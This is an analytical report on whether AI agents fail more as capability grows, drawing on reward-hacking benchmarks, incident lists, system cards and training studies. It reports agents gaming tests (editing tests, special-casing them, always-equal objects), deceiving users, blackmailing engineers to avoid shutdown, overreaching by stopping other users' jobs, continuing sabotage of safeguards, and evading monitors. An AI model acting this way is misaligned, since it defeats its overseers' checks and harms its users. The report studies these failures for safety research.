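GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated at similar rates on the software tasks with contradictory tests, 54 and 50 percent. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the Claude models' cheating. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14 percent of cases: editing tests, writing code that detected a particular test, writing code that counted its own runs so it could return different outputs for the same input, and creating objects that compared as equal to anything.

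Making the tests read-only worked well on Claude Opus 4.1 because it blocked the method that model relied on, but it did not block the other three methods. So two agents with nearly the same failure rate can need very different amounts of safety work, depending on how many failure modes produce that rate.

### Shortcuts on tasks that can be done honestly

An agent in ordinary use usually has an honest way to finish its task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs that they could complete either properly or by taking shortcuts. In one job, the agent had to find certain records in a large log. An agent running o3 noticed an index file that the task description never mentioned and copied the answers from it, which took two steps instead of about eight. The index was what this report calls a discovered affordance. When Thaman removed access to it, the agent did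 the job honestly.

The models' cheating rates ranged from zero to 13.9 percent, and they followed general ability only loosely:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between completing tasks and cheating is about 0.26, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

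The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share a base model. V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's task success rate was only 3.4 percentage points higher, but it cheated 23 times as often. Thaman cautions that all of their later training differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause. Even so, the gap in cheating is far too large to be explained by the difference in task success.

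Agents cheated more on longer jobs. The rate stayed low for one or two linked tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task being the first whose result the agent could not check. If that is right, the jump is due more to what the fifth task required than to the number of tasks.

Every model also cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's cheating rate rose from zero to 1.2 percent, and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The shortcuts were the same in both versions, but a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls in the harder version instead of 12. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier tasks, but in their experiment an agent often had to understand a complicated program before it could cheat, so a harder task made cheating harder too. Both results make sense if agents cheat when a shortcut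 takes little effort compared with honest work.

This finding makes a low failure rate less reassuring. As agents improve, people give them harder jobs, and a model that never cheats on today's tasks may cheat on those. But the increase in cheating was small for the best models, and for any one of them it could have been chance.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The most recent comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It includes 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. The two companies' models took the first seven places. At the other end, xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

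GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available. If a larger effective action space always made failure more frequent, they should have ranked near the bottom of the tracker. But the tracker doesn't show that capability makes agents honest, since the leading companies may have spent more on training their agents not to cheat.

A model's ranking also depends on the kind of failure measured. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The attacks succeeded 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time, respectively. An earlier contest suggests that general ability alone does little to protect a model from such attacks. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*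 reports that nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in the spring of 2025. Attackers succeeded against every model, and a model's resistance had little to do with its size or general ability.

Gray Swan argues that the target cheating rate should be very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of such cases has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. It is unclear how often agents doing real work face temptations as strong as those designed by testers.

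### What else differs between models

None of these comparisons isolates capability. Pan and colleagues could enlarge a network and change nothing else, but commercial models differ in their training data, their safety training and often the software that runs them. A newer model is usually more capable and better trained to behave, so failure rates could fall even if greater capability alone would raise them. A rise in failure rates could equally come from a change in training, as the DeepSeek pair suggests.

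Counts of cheating are also imperfect. NIST, the US standards agency, counted cheating on several benchmarks but warned that the models and the number of attempts varied by benchmark. Its reviewers confirmed each case but could not rule out having missed others. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on algorithm problems but only 42 to 65 percent on software tasks. A more capable agent might therefore score better partly because its cheating is harder to spot. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem because an agent can pass its tests only by cheating.

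Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic thought the figure was low enough not to change its overall assessment.

### Systematic or erratic failures

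A failure rate also doesn't show whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Suppose two agents each cheat in 4 percent of runs over 25 equally weighted scenarios. The first cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario, while the second cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others. Under the incoherence measure that Hägele and colleagues use, with squared error, the first agent scores 96 percent and the second scores zero. A single test of the scenario where the second agent cheats would expose it, but the first agent could pass several tests in a row in any scenario.

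Hägele and colleagues ask whether very capable systems will mostly fail consistently, as if pursuing a wrong goal, or erratically, more like an industrial accident. They found that longer reasoning went with more erratic failures. This might only have meant that hard questions take longer, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but markedly more erratic.

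They then built an artificial task with a precisely known goal. They trained language models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models ended up closer to that point, but their consistent error shrank much faster than their random error. The models seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

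Part of Hägele and colleagues' explanation is a version of premise 1. They argue that as models gain broader abilities, their effective state and action space expands, making it harder to get them to act consistently towards any single goal. A larger action space would then make accidents more likely and the determined pursuit of a bad goal less likely, but the researchers didn't test this mechanism.

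When Hägele and colleagues averaged a model's answers over several attempts, the variance (random error) fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias (systematic error) did not change. Averaging suits exam questions better than actions, because an agent can't send an email several times and average the results.

The results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, whose larger networks failed in a consistent way. This is probably because the goals differed. Pan and colleagues used deliberately wrong rewards, whereas Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the training goals fitted them well. They add that if a training goal is badly specified, the resulting error could come to dominate, because better models would reduce every other kind. The example of the car on the ramp fits this explanation.

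### Forty-four incidents

Tests show only what agents do in situations that the test designers thought to build. METR looked beyond tests and collected cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, which it published in its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The report drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

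METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scored each on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception. Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of what it had done, so METR believes routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

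The scale is useful because each level corresponds to the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent, which frequency doesn't measure. But a Claude model did the detailed scoring, often from brief public descriptions, and METR can't rule out that companies missed or did not report much worse incidents.

The total doesn't measure failure rates. METR chose its own 18 cases from more than 100 instances of successful cheating because they were the most interesting, and nobody knows how many runs produced the public cases. Differences in disclosure also skew the list. Thirteen of the 44 cases involve Claude Mythos Preview, more than for any other model METR names among the public cases, but those 13 come from a document in which Anthropic described it as the best-behaved model it had released.

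The number of known failure modes can grow for a similar reason. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. Its follow-up work describes four other failure modes, in which agents alter records, hide a change to a program, mislabel a transcript or coach a person standing in for someone else. Blackmail became rarer, but the list of known failure modes grew, partly because researchers looked for new ones.

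### Fewer failures and more risk

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of failures becoming rarer but more severe. In the system card published with the model in April 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's reckless or destructive actions were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, gives the failure rates on a test of destructive actions as 25.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview.

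Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos Preview probably posed a greater alignment risk than any model it had released before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* counts this among the most important admissions in the card. Anthropic explains its judgment by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger by leading harder climbs in more remote places.

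The card gives three reasons. A more capable model does more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding. It often solves problems in ways ordinary users find hard to follow. And because it is usually reliable, people give it more autonomy and more powerful ways to act, and watch it less closely.

These reasons affect different parts of a simple product:

total expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

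The failure rate on the destructive-action test fell about tenfold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. With the same drop in real use, total harm would still rise if the number of tasks multiplied by the harm per failure grew more than tenfold. For example, four times as many tasks and three times the harm per failure would leave total harm about 17 percent higher. Anthropic's claim is plausible under these assumptions, but it depends on a judgement about severity that is much harder to check than a failure rate.

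Some of the evidence for that judgement comes from Anthropic's own use of the model, where Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, a researcher told the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped similar jobs for every user, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic is fairly confident that such incidents were reckless attempts to finish a task rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal. Outside evaluators also gave the model a conversation in which it appeared to have begun sabotaging its own safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

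When Anthropic first let its staff use the model, it did not know how serious these problems were. Its automated audits did not reproduce long sessions on networked computers well, and the incidents occurred in those sessions. All the versions it used looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every test that isolated the model's own tendencies. The low failure rate in testing was therefore accurate for the conditions tested but a poor guide to how severe failures could be.

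Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for previous models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. In August, the month after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

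## Whether one principle can cover many failures

Developers can fix an agent's failures one at a time, or try to teach it something general that prevents many at once. If premise 4 is right, only the first, slower approach works, because fixing known failures does not help with new ones.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The theoretical argument for premise 4 comes from the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, which Yudkowsky described on Arbital. An agent blocked from one plan tends to pick a close variant, because whatever made the blocked plan score well makes its variants score well too.

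The main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness:

1. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage.
2. Its programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They add a large penalty for doing so.
3. The AI gets slightly smarter and switches to cocaine. The programmers penalise every drug on the prohibited list, so the AI considers inventing a new one.
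4. The programmers penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people. The AI thinks of building a separate machine to do it, then of paying humans to do it, then of advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily.
5. After one more penalty the AI goes back to the garbage. It keeps improving until the programmers can no longer change it, and then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce opiates of their own.

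Each patch works until the AI gains new options, so the patched version's good behaviour is weak evidence that the next version will behave well.

Arbital gives three preconditions. The agent must be searching for plans that meet some criterion, so that blocking one plan leads it to another. The domain must be too rich for people to describe every plan similar to a banned one. And the developers must be unable to define exactly what they value. Chess programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't have to keep patching the definition.

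A real case comes from Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame in the early 1980s. The rules required each fleet to hold back some ships as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so they could trade places with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swap. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was to have a damaged ship sink itself so it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

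### Is the problem only with patched goals?

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, commented on the Arbital article. He agreed with most of it but thought it was an argument against one way of building AI, in which developers write down a goal and then add penalties for bad ways of reaching it. He expected reasonable people to avoid that design because it looks doomed. He argued that if people can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximise anything they have defined.

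Yudkowsky replied that the alternatives might have the same problem. Christiano favoured agents that do what a person would approve of, and Yudkowsky bet that such an agent would turn out to maximise something over a rich space once somebody worked out the details. Yudkowsky also agreed to state in the article that the problem arises from that kind of search.

Modern language-model agents fall somewhere between these positions. Developers reward them for proxies and patch the loopholes, though nobody writes their goals as a formula with a list of penalties. Making the tests read-only in ImpossibleBench was one such patch, and it left three other ways of cheating open.

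An agent could also treat patches as examples of a more general rule. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and, after the owner forbids that too, a red one. A child scolded for breaking the white vase would understand that the blue one was also off limits, and a robot that looked for the rule behind the patches might understand this too.

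One principle can cover many failures when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of the colours of vases that shouldn't be broken. But if people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that it should get people to press the button. A dozen patches about vases would also have to generalise very far to produce a rule against locking up small children.

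Arbital argues that learning from examples is unlikely to work well because human concepts hide a lot of complexity. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a very irregular set of molecules, which a few labelled examples would not be enough to define. The article acknowledges that an agent that fully understood human values could simply be told to avoid bad versions of a plan. This exception matters more now that language models learn a great deal about what people value before anyone gives them a task.

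### How contracts cope with gaps

Employers and lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function to an employment contract. A *complete contingent contract* would state what a worker gets for every action in every possible circumstance. Economists and legal scholars consider such contracts usually impossible because people can't foresee every circumstance, extra terms cost money to draft, and courts can't verify everything that matters. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

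Contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention vases either. Her contract contains *implied terms*, obligations that nobody wrote down but that a court or the community would recognise. If she ignored them, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed.

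Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function in this way. They think programming in a list of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The worker should probably let the vase break if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need, but perhaps not if those patients consider the vase sacred.

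Contract theory also suggests leaving some rewards out. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay by test scores, because scores are easy to measure and would draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. Similarly, a developer might weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving still has some effect.

If agents could fill gaps in a specification as workers do, a short one would cover cases that nobody had listed, and premise 4 would be false. But an agent would have to both predict what people would condemn and be deterred by their condemnation. Language models have become good at the prediction. The models that METR questioned about cheating could predict that users would not want it, but they had cheated anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield foresaw that machines would be hard to deter, since fines and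 lost wages don't transfer easily to them. Even people don't always respect the spirit of a rule. As Arbital points out, when a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to the nearest one that is still legal.

### Why safe behaviour may be harder to learn

Developers often teach safety by training an agent to imitate a careful teacher. Earlier studies found that an agent's skill frequently carries over to new tasks even when its safe behaviour does not. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) investigated whether better training could fix this or whether safety is inherently harder to transfer than skill.

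Their explanation uses the *Lipschitz constant*, which measures how sharply a function's output can change when its input changes. Here the input V is a task and the output *f*(V) is the right way to behave:

Lip(*f*) = the largest value of ‖*f*(V<sub>1</sub>) − *f*(V<sub>2</sub>)‖ / ‖V<sub>1</sub> − V<sub>2</sub>‖ over all pairs of different tasks

With a constant of 2, moving the task by one unit changes the right behaviour by at most two units. An agent that has practised only some tasks has to infer the right behaviour for the tasks in between, which is easier when the constant is small. If a drone's destination moves by ten centimetres, the direct route hardly changes. But if a forbidden zone lies in the way, the same move can switch the shortest safe route from the left side of the zone to the right.

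Slutzky and colleagues proved a result of this kind for linear control, where the next state of a system depends on its current state *x*, the controller's action *u* and an outside disturbance *w*:

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = A*x*<sub>*t*</sub> + B*u*<sub>*t*</sub> + D*w*<sub>*t*</sub>

The task tells the controller how much each kind of deviation matters. An "unsafe" controller does best on average when the disturbances are random, and a "safe" one does best against the worst possible disturbance. Let K<sub>unsafe</sub> and K<sub>safe</sub> be the functions that turn a task into each controller. Under several technical conditions,

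Lip(K<sub>safe</sub>) ≥ [α<sup>3</sup> / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖<sup>2</sup>‖R<sup>−1</sup>‖))] × Lip(K<sub>unsafe</sub>)

‖A‖ measures how strongly the state carries over from one step to the next, ‖B‖ measures how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R<sup>−1</sup>‖ is larger when actions are penalized less. The alignment factor α, which is at most 1, measures how nearly these matrices reach their extreme values in the same direction.

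The guarantee is useful only if the factor in brackets exceeds 1. In one set of simulations, ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R<sup>−1</sup>‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, which makes the factor 0.243/‖A‖. When ‖A‖ is 0.05, the safe function must be at least 4.9 times as steep as the unsafe one. When ‖A‖ is 0.35, the theorem guarantees only that it is at least 0.7 times as steep, so the safe function could be less steep. In the simulations, the safe function was consistently steeper, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

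### Linear control, a drone and customer records

Slutzky and colleagues then trained student agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In the linear-control experiment, the student practised on 800 tasks and was tested on 200 new ones. In the second experiment, a simulated four-rotor drone learned to fly to 30 targets and then had to reach 10 others. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another withstood gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight.

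The third student was a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, which learned to update customer records by imitating GPT-5.2. It was trained on 24 kinds of task and tested on 6 new ones. The safe teacher followed seven rules. For example, it warned the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number with too many or too few digits.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
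|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Ignores safety | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Withstands gusts | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

For customer records, the error is the share of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. For the other settings, it is the squared difference from the teacher's action, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action.

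The students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks they copied the safe teachers much less accurately. In linear control, more training did not remove this difference. When the student learned the controllers directly from 64,000 tasks, its error on new tasks was 12.7 percent for the safe teacher and 0.14 percent for the other.

But the gap was much smaller for customer records, the setting most like a real agent. On new tasks, the error with a safe teacher was 119 times as large in linear control, six to eight times as large for the quadcopter, and only 1.5 times as large for customer records. The last figure is based on exact matching, a different measure, so the comparison is rough. Exact matching may also exaggerate the gap, because a correct warning in different words counts as wrong, and the safe teacher gave more warnings.

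Slutzky and colleagues measured how well the students imitated their teachers, not how often the students did something dangerous. The study tested only imitation as a training method, and the theorem covers only disturbances in linear systems. The language model had one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It was never shown the seven rules and had to infer them from the teacher's actions.

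That last limitation matters most for premise 4. The safe action may change sharply from one task to the next while the reason for it stays the same. The sentence "Warn the user before saving personal data" covers both creating an account and updating a contact. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the relationship between tasks and safety, and a written principle might be one.

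### Teaching the reasons

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, and explains its reasons at length because it expects this to make good values more likely.

Anthropic's most detailed test of this approach began with a failure that fits premise 4. Nearly all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for chatbots, but when researchers gave the models tools and put them in fictional dilemmas, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. What the models had learned in conversation did not carry over when they had more ways to act.

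They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it then chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
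| Conversations advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Showing the model the right choice in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little, but giving it good reasons for that choice helped much more. In the conversations in the last row, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the model still made harmful choices 19 percent of the time.

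The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test could prevent misbehaviour in the test without removing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Premise 4 therefore held for training on dilemmas like those in the test, but not for the broader training.

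Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of scenarios and have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

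### Rules with and without explanations

A related experiment shows that a stated reason can determine what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents about its values. One set attributed the model's cheese preferences to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a preference for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

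Li and colleagues used the same method on dilemmas in which an AI learns that its company may replace it. They trained two open models on documents explaining why self-preservation can distort judgement, and then on ordinary conversations. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. A standard method that trains models on examples with written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. With much more data, the standard method matched these results on one of the models.

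They also extended a list of five rules in two ways, adding either explanations or many detailed subrules of the same total length. Both reduced harmful actions. The clearest difference was in how often a model twisted its own rules to justify doing harm. In one model this happened in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with explanations.

Other groups have reported similar transfer. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) found that small add-ons trained on text about a constitution made a model better at resisting attempts to get round its safeguards, although the text contained no such attempts and no harmful requests. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios led to improvements on dozens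 of tests, including some outside the areas used in training.

### Principles that models state but don't follow

The most thorough test of training on documents is less encouraging. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model decides which of five trading ships to send on a run, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest ship. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

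The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so anyone who only talked to it would have missed the change.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues gave models examples of five of seven rules and covered the other two only in the documents. Models learned the five rules fully, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them. This is real transfer, but much too weak to rely on for an important rule.

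Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence further. Some models reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the profitable ship. Like the models METR questioned, they could state the norm but did not give it enough weight.

Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. Their results are compatible with Anthropic's, since Kutasov and colleagues got their best results by combining documents with good examples. Together the studies suggest that a principle can cover many unlisted cases if the rest of the training is consistent with it. Developers would then have to keep contradictions out of a very large body of training data, which is not obviously easier than listing failures.

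### When bad behaviour spreads

Harmful lessons can carry over just as broadly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave harmful answers to a set of selected questions 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

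The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. But it did appear when Betley and colleagues trained a model on number sequences, often including numbers such as 666, that an AI had written under instructions to be evil. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was.

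If many kinds of harm have a common source inside the model, developers may be able to block them together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that harmful training in four unrelated areas drew on the same small set of patterns in a model's internal activity, and that these patterns existed before the training began. Suppressing them during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4 percent. This worked without anyone listing the harmful behaviours, which premise 4 would lead us to doubt was possible.

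It is less clear how far that result extends. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as unresolved and notes that measured rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers. Models trained on different harmful data can also go wrong in different ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking, the kind of failure that Kutasov and colleagues excluded from their claims.

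Harmful training examples do not always override good ones. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the examples contained insecure code. A little harmless training afterwards greatly reduced it. By contrast, 2 percent was enough to overturn the charter, perhaps because the training had to undo only a newly learned preference in that model.

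More capable models may generalise more broadly from both good and bad training. Emergent misalignment was almost absent in weaker models and reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. In the trading experiments, documents about the charter had no effect on the smallest model, which had four billion parameters. The evidence comes from only a few models, and one model family did not show the trend for misalignment. If the trend holds, premise 4 becomes weaker as agents improve, because each good lesson prevents more failures, but a mistake in training also causes more of them.

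## How much testing a larger action space needs

Even if one principle prevents many failures, developers still have to check that an agent follows it. Part of Premise 3 is that this checking requires more tests as the effective action space grows. How many more depends on what the tests have to achieve. In the table below, a setting is anything testers can vary, such as whether an email comes from a stranger.

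| Aim of the tests | How the number of tests grows |
|---|---|
| Try every combination of settings | Exponentially with the number of settings |
| Try every combination of any three settings | With the logarithm of the number of settings |
| Show that failures are rarer than a chosen rate | In inverse proportion to that rate, however many settings there are |
| Find one more unknown failure mode | By a roughly constant factor for each discovery |

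The number of tests grows as fast as the combinatorial argument predicts only if testers try every combination. Methods that need fewer tests depend on assumptions that hold fairly well for ordinary software and less well for agents.

### Trying everything

Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. At one test per second, testing every combination would take 17 minutes for the first set and 34 years for the second. The NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) calls exhaustive testing impossible for real-world software. Developers have never tested ordinary programs exhaustively, so the size of the action space alone can't show that agents are untestable.

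Even trying everything once would not be enough for an agent, because it may behave well in one run and badly in the next on the same input, whereas a conventional program usually gives the same output each time.

### Covering every small interaction

Many software faults appear only when certain settings coincide. A router might fail only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic is heavy. If no fault involves more than *t* settings at once, testers can use a *covering array* instead of testing every combination of all the settings. A covering array is a list of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* settings appears at least once.

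Suppose that testers of the office assistant vary three things and want to cover every pair:

| Test | Sender is a stranger | Message has an attachment | User is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests cover every pair of conditions, whereas covering every combination of all three would take eight. But no test has a yes in every column, so these tests will miss the problem if the assistant misbehaves only when a stranger sends an attachment while the user is away.

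The savings are larger when there are more settings. Kuhn and colleagues use the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and underline, each of which can be on or off. Testing every combination of all ten options would take 1,024 tests, but 13 are enough to cover every combination of any three. Each test sets all ten options, so it covers one combination for each of the 120 possible groups of three, or 120 of the 960 combinations to be covered.

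The number of tests grows so slowly because a random test already covers a great deal. Let there be *n* settings with *v* possible values each, and let C(*n*, *t*) be the number of ways to choose *t* of them. A random test contains any particular combination of *t* values with probability 1/*v*<sup>*t*</sup>. After N random tests, the expected number of combinations still missing is

C(*n*, *t*) × *v*<sup>*t*</sup> × (1 − 1/*v*<sup>*t*</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

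Once this number is below one, some list of N tests must miss nothing. Solving for N gives approximately

N ≈ *v*<sup>*t*</sup> × ln[C(*n*, *t*) × *v*<sup>*t*</sup>]

For fixed *v* and *t*, this grows with the logarithm of *n*. With on/off settings and groups of three, the exact calculation gives:

| Settings | All combinations | Tests sufficient to cover every group of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 52 |
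| 20 | about 1 million | 69 |
| 100 | about 10<sup>30</sup> | 106 |
| 1,000 | about 10<sup>301</sup> | 158 |

A carefully built array can be much smaller, as the 13 tests for the word processor show.

The number of tests needed depends far more on the number of values per setting (here, tools) than on the number of settings (steps). Suppose testers could dictate an agent's steps and wanted to cover every combination of tools at any three of its ten steps. With 10 tools, about 11,700 of the 10 billion possible sequences would be enough. Doubling the number of steps to 20 would raise this only to about 13,900, but doubling the number of tools would raise it to about 110,000. The number of tests would grow roughly as the cube of the number of tools, which is faster than proportional growth but much slower than exponential growth.

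### How many factors does a failure involve?

The assumption that few settings interact has good support in ordinary software. In a NASA database system that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, 67 percent of the failures needed only one setting to trigger them, 93 percent needed at most two, and 98 percent needed at most three. Across the several kinds of system NIST studied, no failure needed more than six. Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues likewise report in *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* that almost all defects come from interactions between a few settings. But testing pairs alone may miss 10 to 40 percent of bugs or more, which is too many for critical systems.

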